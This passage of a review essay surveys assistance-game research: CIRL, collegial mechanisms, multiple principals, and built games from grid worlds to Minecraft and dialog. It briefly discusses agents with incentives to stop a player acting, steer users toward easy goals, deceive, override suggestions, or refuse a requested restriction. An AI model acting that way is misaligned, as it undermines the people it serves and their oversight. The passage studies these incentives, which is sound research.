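As a remedy, Fickinger's group proposes learning from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them, which they call a *collegial* mechanism. Let β be the weight of a person's reward from her own demonstration relative to her reward from what the agent does later. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If she demonstrates something other than her favourite, she loses at least β, and misleading the agent can gain her at most 10. If β is above 10, honesty is always best. The group suggests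 that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where a racist message has consequences for the sender.

A smaller β still helps. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties settled at random. If the other two vote for one person's second and third choices, voting for her favourite would produce a three-way tie, so she may vote for her second choice instead. If her vote affects her only through the result, a third of all possible preferences give her reason to switch. If she also receives whatever she votes for, and values it as much as the result, only a ninth do.

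However, this remedy works worst for agents that do the most. In the office game, a person makes two items and the agent makes ninety. Her work counts for about a forty-fifth as much as the agent's, so she loses very little by making two misleading paperclips. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledged that the demonstration matters less to a person the more often the agent acts afterwards.

Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little. Ann makes staples and Ben makes paperclips, so an agent that learns only their favourites has no reason to make the mixture, which has the highest total utility. In the group's second mechanism, the agent hands control to one person at a time and lets her action take effect only if she hasn't chosen it before. Ann gains nothing by choosing staples again, so she moves on to her second choice. In a simplified model with M options, the best possible total utility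 is at most √(M log M) times what this agent achieves on average, up to a constant factor. This is weaker than the guarantee for one person, where learning the favourite is enough.

### One principal is not always one person

Hadfield-Menell describes CIRL, which has a single human, as modelling "dyadic value alignment", meaning value alignment between two parties. This usage does not support the view that an assistance game with one human models intent alignment and a game with many models value alignment. One reason to hold that view is that an agent serving several people must decide how much weight to give each person's preferences, and trying to do what Ann wants does not tell it how much Ben matters.

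An institution is a counterexample. Suppose the office agent works for a committee of three that decides by majority vote. The committee is the agent's only principal, and the agent is intent aligned if it tries to carry out the committee's decisions. Three people's preferences affect what the agent makes, but the vote has already combined them, so the agent doesn't need to weight them itself.

CIRL may be unable to represent this principal, however. Suppose the members rank the options as follows:

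- The first prefers staples to paperclips, and paperclips to the mixture.
- The second prefers paperclips to the mixture, and the mixture to staples.
- The third prefers the mixture to staples, and staples to paperclips.

The committee prefers staples to paperclips, paperclips to the mixture, and the mixture to staples, each by two votes to one. No reward function can rank three options in a circle, so there is no θ for the agent to learn. The committee can still reach a decision by fixing the order of its votes. If it votes on staples against paperclips first and then on the winner against the mixture, the mixture wins. A human assistant could easily carry out that decision. The committee also learns its decision only by voting, whereas the human in CIRL knows θ from the start.

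A game with many principals does not require an ambitious θ either. Three colleagues who share a room could have an agent that learns what temperature each of them likes and sets the heating. The agent needs a rule for settling disagreements, but it learns almost nothing about what they value in life. In a single-principal game, θ can include the welfare of all humanity if the one human cares about it.

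With several principals, somebody has to choose how to settle their conflicts. If Ann and Ben agree to equal weights, an agent that makes the mixture is doing what they want as a pair. If the designer chose the weights without asking them, the agent is applying her idea of fairness, which might be a good one, to their preferences.

Travis LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we can't say whether a system is aligned without saying with whom. He takes the economic model of a principal who delegates work to an agent and identifies three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, unequal information, and differences between principals. His principals include users, designers and companies, but also people whom the system merely affects. A system can therefore be well aligned with one principal and misaligned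 with another, as when Robbie, out of loyalty to Harriet, delays the secretary-general's plane.

LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly than intent alignment allows. The secretary-general never asked Robbie to do anything, so Robbie isn't failing to help her in Christiano's sense. But LaCroix's broader usage makes it harder to call Robbie aligned without qualification.

He also argues that aligning AI with "the values of humanity" is impossible at any useful level of detail, because the more people we include, the fewer specific preferences they all share. This is a good argument against a machine that acts only on what everyone agrees about, but it does not refute Harsanyi's weighted sum, which gives an answer even when Ann and Ben agree about very little. LaCroix's stronger point is that better engineering alone cannot settle whose interests count, because that choice is a matter of governance.

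He expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people, though he presents this as a hypothesis. He gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an easier case because it has a narrow target and directly affects few people. The office agent that makes ninety staples for one person is easier still. If it bought stationery for a whole city, it would also affect taxpayers, suppliers and people living beside the wire factory, and its designer would have to decide whether to include their preferences in the reward.

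## The questions applied to assistance games that have been built

Nearly all the assistance games that researchers have built have one human, one agent and one small task, and in the early ones a computer program played the human. The designers still had to decide everything that CIRL's definition leaves open, and those choices show how they understood CIRL in practice.

### A lesson on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 on a grid, where θ represents how much a simulated human likes being near each of three or ten points. The human steers the robot for the first half of the game while it watches. The robot then starts again from a random square, uses a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to estimate θ, and heads for squares where the estimated reward is high.

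They compared two ways of steering. An expert drives straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. A teacher passes through the other good area as well. To find the teacher's route, the researchers gave each possible route a score:

score = reward along the route − η × mismatch

The mismatch is the squared difference between the time the route spends near each point and the time the robot would expect someone with the true θ to spend there. The number η sets how much the lesson matters. Suppose the expert's route earns 10 with a mismatch of 4, and a route through both areas earns 9 with a mismatch of 1. If η is 0, the expert's route scores higher, 10 to 9. If η is 1, the other route scores higher, 8 to 6.

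The group drew 500 random θs for each setting and tried both kinds of steering on each θ. After watching the teacher, the robot had lower regret and a more accurate estimate of θ. The gain in accuracy was larger with three points than with ten, which the group took to mean that three are easier to teach. The experiment shows that teaching can help a robot of this kind, but it did not test whether people would teach this way, because the simulated teacher followed a rule the researchers had designed around the robot's learning method.

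The game has a very narrow θ. It also can't test how the robot responds to an order to stop, because the human has no moves once the robot starts steering itself.

### Cooks who send signals

The human does keep acting in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, where θ is a recipe and the players earn a reward only if they make the right meal. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. Waiting signals that she wants soup, much like doing nothing to ask for a sandwich, but only a robot that expects her to teach it understands the signal.

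The group then computed how often the pair would make the right meal when there were four recipes and the robot assigned each the same probability. Here a higher β means a more rational human, whereas in the bottle example it meant a less rational one.

| The simulated human | She acts like an expert and the robot expects it | She teaches and the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Very erratic (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
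| Less erratic (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Slightly erratic (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The two columns differ in the human's behaviour as well as the robot's, so the table can't show which produced the gain. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the two separately in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. When the human taught, the pair made the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time, averaged over what the robot expected of her, and this held even if she was erratic. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she wasn't. Much of the gain therefore comes from the human. A small pilot study with real people gave some encouragement that people do teach robots,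 but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

The planning shortcut described earlier made their larger kitchens possible. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the shortcut took five seconds. The shortcut also works without assuming that the human is rational. It only needs the probability that she chooses each action, given how good each action is for her. Their largest game had about ten billion states, but the robot was still choosing among a handful of recipes.

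A robot that expects signals is also easier to correct, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows with a person and a robot stacking blocks. The person wants one of two shapes. For the first shape, the next block has to go at the side. For the second, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.3, and she puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as though she were alone expects this move every time if she wants the first shape and half the time if she wants the second. Its updated probability for the first shape is

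0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46,

so it goes on to build the second. A block on top would only confirm its mistake. She has no other useful move, so she can't get the shape she wants. The same thing happens whenever the starting probability is below ⅓, however rational the robot thinks she is.

A robot that expects to be taught takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, because someone who wanted the second shape could have made this clear by putting the block on top. The correction therefore works.

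Other researchers have worried that such a robot depends more on its model of the human, since she may not be trying to teach it anything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that, whether or not the model is accurate, the robot responds more to what she does, which gives her more control over the result. That is a fair point about blocks, but in the kitchen, if a cook who wants salad stops to answer the phone, the robot may respond to the pause by making soup.

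### A human who is still finding out

In all these games the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between several arms, like those of slot machines, that pay out at unknown rates. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round and the robot chooses which arm to pull. She then sees the payout, but the robot sees only her suggestions. Here θ is the list of payout rates, which she has to learn from experience and the robot has to learn from her suggestions.

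A robot can easily help someone who knows the best arm and only occasionally suggests the wrong one. It can pull the arm she has suggested most often, and its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The same robot can fail a person who is still learning, like the visitor who had never tried tea or coffee. Suppose tea is always worth 0.5 to her, while coffee is worth 1 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. Her first coffee is bad, so she asks for tea from then on. If the robot gives her what she asks for, she loses 0.3 a day on average, and neither of them finds out.

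Chan and colleagues proved that a pair can get stuck like this. They also proved that a better robot can avoid it by continuing to retry every arm, but less and less often. With this robot, the pair eventually settles on the best arm, provided that the arm she suggests most often is the one with the best record so far.

In their experiments, the game had four arms and lasted 50 rounds. The group trained the robot, a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds, to assist one kind of simulated learner at a time. This table shows how much the robot's help added to the total payout.

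| How the simulated human chooses | Robot trained on this kind of learner | Robot assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays with an arm after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it could be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
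| Nearly optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot with the wrong model was worse than no robot in four cases out of five, even though it always had the right objective, to get her the highest payout. This result quantifies the problem of the office agent that took its principal to mean the opposite of what they meant.

The people who do best alone are not always the easiest to help. The learner who gained most from the right robot plays badly alone because she switches arms after every loss, and even the best arm sometimes gives no reward. But the robot can infer from her next suggestion exactly what the last pull returned, and it can use that information better than she does. With its help, her regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

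This game is closer to the case of the travel agent whose client doesn't yet know whether she wants mountains or the sea, although the client's tastes must stay fixed while she discovers them. It is less reassuring on the question about stopping, because the robot can override every suggestion, and a good robot sometimes does so on purpose to let her try something new. In a variant where the robot chooses between pulling an arm and letting her pull one, the trained robot first tried the arms for her, then watched which ones she preferred, and then took over for the remaining rounds. This is fully updated deference on a very small scale. It does no harm in a game with four arms where the robot's hypotheses always include the true θ.

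### Houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* has a far larger θ. A player and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Only the player sees the blueprint, which is θ. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong change subtracts 1.

The best version of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm built only about 7 per cent of the house. The researchers think this is because most of an untrained assistant's guesses are wrong, so it mainly learns to build nothing. Their method separates guessing the blueprint from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each cell and what the player will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. With the same simulated player,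 this assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the player needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

One way the researchers tried to fix the ordinary algorithm was to reward the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They pointed out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from acting so that it can do the work itself. A designer can thus remove the assistant's incentive to help by making what looks like a change to the training method.

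They also took more care over the human model than earlier work had. They recorded five people building houses, alone and with an experienced player's help, and tested eight models against the recordings. Models that only maximized reward built far too fast, finishing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, when people had finished 25 per cent. Models that imitated people predicted individual moves well, but small errors accumulated, and after twenty minutes the best of these models had finished 71 per cent of the house, while people had finished 95 per cent. A model that combined imitation and planning finished 91 per cent, and the researchers used that model to train their assistant.

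In a study with real players, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with a human expert. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the expert's at 4.0, and the other AI assistant's at 1.7. The other assistant's training imitated the early stages of training a chatbot, in which a model first learns to predict what people do and then to copy a human helper. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant. The researchers didn't compare it with full RLHF, which they found hard to apply to this game, so the study doesn't test their claim that assistance games could replace RLHF.

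The assistant responded well to corrections. If it built the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. But it treated a correction as evidence about the blueprint, and every blueprint in training was a house, so it never learned that a player might want it to stop building altogether.

### Assistants that talk

A player who could speak would tell the assistant how tall the walls should be. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worked on an assistant that follows instructions by inferring the goal behind them. *AssistanceZero* describes their assistance game as one of the small earlier ones, and cautions that human models based on planning, like the one they used, can differ significantly from real people.

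In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), Ma, Qu and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, replaced θ with a changing set of goals written in plain English, because nobody can list every goal that might come up in an ordinary conversation. In their example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then says the cake is vanilla and for twelve people, and later rules out dairy. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied, and a goal leaves the set once achieved.

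Exact calculation is impossible with such an open set, so the group approximates it with a large language model. The model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In one version, it compares the sets in pairs. The likelier set gets two winning points and the other gets two losing points. In a tie, each set gets one winning point if both seem likely, or one losing point if neither does. A set's average is the share of its points that are winning points, so a set that wins two comparisons and ties as unlikely in a third averages 0.8, or four out of five. The agent acts on sets with a high enough average and can ask about the others.

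Ma and colleagues tested this method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. They report that it matched users' intentions better than agents that kept no explicit list of goals. However, the conversations were with simulated users. A language model judged the results, and people checked that its judgements were reasonable. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal.

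The changing set is more realistic than a fixed θ, but an agent that planned ahead would have the same reason to steer her towards easy goals as the agent that hinted about staples. The method of Ma and colleagues doesn't plan in this way, so the incentive is present in the game they define but not in the agent they built.

Language models can also help when both partners have private information. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, studied a construction task in which each partner has a private view of the goal. Their system uses a language model to infer what its partner has in mind and conventional software to check that each move is physically possible. People who worked with it needed fewer steps, and trusted it more afterwards, than people who worked with a version that didn't make this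 inference or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Because the robot also has private information, this task is closer to the general two-player problem than to CIRL.

*AssistanceZero* also sketches how to train a chatbot as an assistance game. The players' actions would be their messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The researchers expect such an assistant to ask more questions and to have less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated human would not fool the judge. In a coding version, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the human, so the assistant would have reason to fix bugs she hadn't noticed. In either version, though, the assistant would have no reason to care about anything missing from the description or the tests.

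### The answers side by side

| Game | What θ covers | Human model | Evidence from real people | What she can do if the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Liking for three or ten points on a map | An expert or a teacher | None | Nothing once it steers itself |
| Kitchen, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* and Malik and colleagues | One of a few recipes | A teacher who may be erratic | A small pilot | Signal with her next action |
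| Bandit, Chan and colleagues | Payout rates that she doesn't know | One of several simulated learners | None | Suggest another arm, which it may refuse |
| Minecraft, *AssistanceZero* | A blueprint | Imitation of recorded players, plus planning | A study with players | Undo a block, which it treats as evidence |
| Conversation, Ma and colleagues | A changing set of goals in words | A language model's judgement of what she probably wants | Checks on the automatic ratings | Say so |

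Several of these papers describe their subject as value alignment, but in every case θ covers one task. The agents try to do whatever their human wants within that task, which makes them small models of intent alignment. None of the designers needed the preference principle, and none had to weigh one person's wishes against another's. The blueprint in Minecraft is far more complicated than a recipe, but it is no closer to a person's values, because a house that matches the blueprint earns full reward even if it blocks the neighbour's light.

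### Helping without a reward parameter

A different approach drops θ and has the agent help by increasing what a person can bring about. The *Assistance games, assistive agents* page of Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, lists two papers of this kind: *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers and colleagues in 2024, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues in 2025. Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of CIRL, worked on both.

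In the kitchen, only the robot can toast bread or purée tomatoes. Both meals need toast, so toasting the bread leaves both possible, but puréeing the tomatoes rules out the salad. An agent that counted the meals still possible would make toast and then refuse to purée anything, so a person who wanted soup would never get it. It would do better to count the meals she can obtain *given how the agent responds to her*. If it purées the tomatoes when she waits and leaves them alone when she adds spinach, she can have either meal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls its block-stacking robot "maximally empowering" for this reason, since the person can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start.

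An agent of this kind avoids some of the failures of a narrow θ. If its measure includes the principal's ability to ride somewhere, it has a reason not to melt down her bicycle, even if nobody told it about bicycles. It also has a reason to leave the off switch working, because stopping the agent is one of the things she can bring about. This reason doesn't weaken as the agent learns about her, so the problem of fully updated deference doesn't arise in its usual form.

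But the agent isn't trying to do what she wants. Suppose she asks it to lock her cigarettes away until Monday and to ignore her if she changes her mind. An assistance-game agent with a suitable θ would agree. An agent that maximizes her options would have a reason to refuse, because locking them away would leave her with fewer options. It treats options as an end, though most people value them largely as a means, and it would give Russell's sadistic Harriet more ways to hurt people. It doesn't fit value alignment either, since its objective doesn't contain the human's values.

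The closest match is corrigibility, together with the general aims that Christiano thought a narrow learner could safely pursue, such as keeping people in control and giving them resources. The agent will often act as an intent-aligned one would, because people usually want options, but the two will act differently when people don't want them.

### What a trained network might be doing

Shah's main doubt about assistance games was that deep learning selects a program by its behaviour on the training inputs, which doesn't ensure that the program reasons like an assistant. He would have been keen to develop the games if general intelligence had looked likely to come from explicit planning or search. In deep learning, though, the intelligence is in the program that training finds, so that program would itself have to keep track of the things people might want and narrow them down by watching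 people.

Suppose one Minecraft assistant infers the blueprint from what the player does, while another has learned to remove every block that resembles one she has just removed. If players in training only ever remove mistakes, the two assistants will behave identically there. But when a player later removes one block to make a window, the first assistant may recognize that she wants a window, while the second will tear down the wall.

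This objection applies only partly to the assistant in *AssistanceZero*, because engineers can read its estimate of the blueprint and its search explicitly uses that estimate. However, the researchers also tested the assistant without the search, so that the network chose moves directly. It built 27.3 per cent of the house, against 27.0 per cent with the search. The search had shaped the network during training, but the finished assistant no longer needed it. We therefore can't infer from its good performance whether it was still weighing possible blueprints when it chose a move.

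The same doubt applies to the proposed chatbot. Training it in an assistance game would reward it for asking useful questions. It might learn to ask because it is uncertain what the user wants, or it might only learn which kinds of request usually call for a question. Shah thought that anyone who tried to ensure it asked out of uncertainty would end up working on the same problems as other alignment researchers. Ma and colleagues keep their list of goals outside the network as readable text, but a language model still determines how the list is used, and they didn't train that model by solving an assistance game.

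The games built so far are still good evidence about incentives, because they show that asking, waiting or accepting a correction increases expected reward for an agent with the game's objective and human model. They are weak evidence that a large network trained in such a game has that objective.

### Why researchers made little use of the games

Lawrence Chan (2026) reviewed the assistive bandit in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still thought its central idea was right, since people often learn what they like only by experiencing it, but he thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting. He considered the main result to be the proof that a robot has to model the human's learning, and thought some of the other theorems did little more than show effort. He also criticized the paper for letting a neural network find the robot's policy instead of working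 out how to turn its idea into a practical algorithm. He would have preferred a small application with data from real people.

The project began in 2017 as a more general theory, in which the human could be learning her reward in any environment. A conference rejected it in 2018. The reviewers asked what the theorems and practical lessons were, and complained that most of the experiments were about bandits. The group then limited the paper to bandits. Chan is now ambivalent about the decision, which got the paper published but removed much of what had made the idea interesting.

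As far as he knows, nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper. He thinks this is mainly because assistance games in general were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, the usual method was RLHF, which resembles what CIRL's inventors had in mind but is much cruder. No human acts alongside the AI during training, and the method doesn't explicitly account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

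*AssistanceZero* is the best reason to think that Chan's verdict on difficulty is too harsh, because it solved a large game and tested the assistant on real players. But its designers could calculate the reward exactly from a blueprint and record people playing the game they wanted to model. Neither is possible when a person asks a chatbot for career advice. The Minecraft game also leaves out the kind of human Chan was writing about, who has to find out what she wants, because its players can see the finished house before they place the first block.
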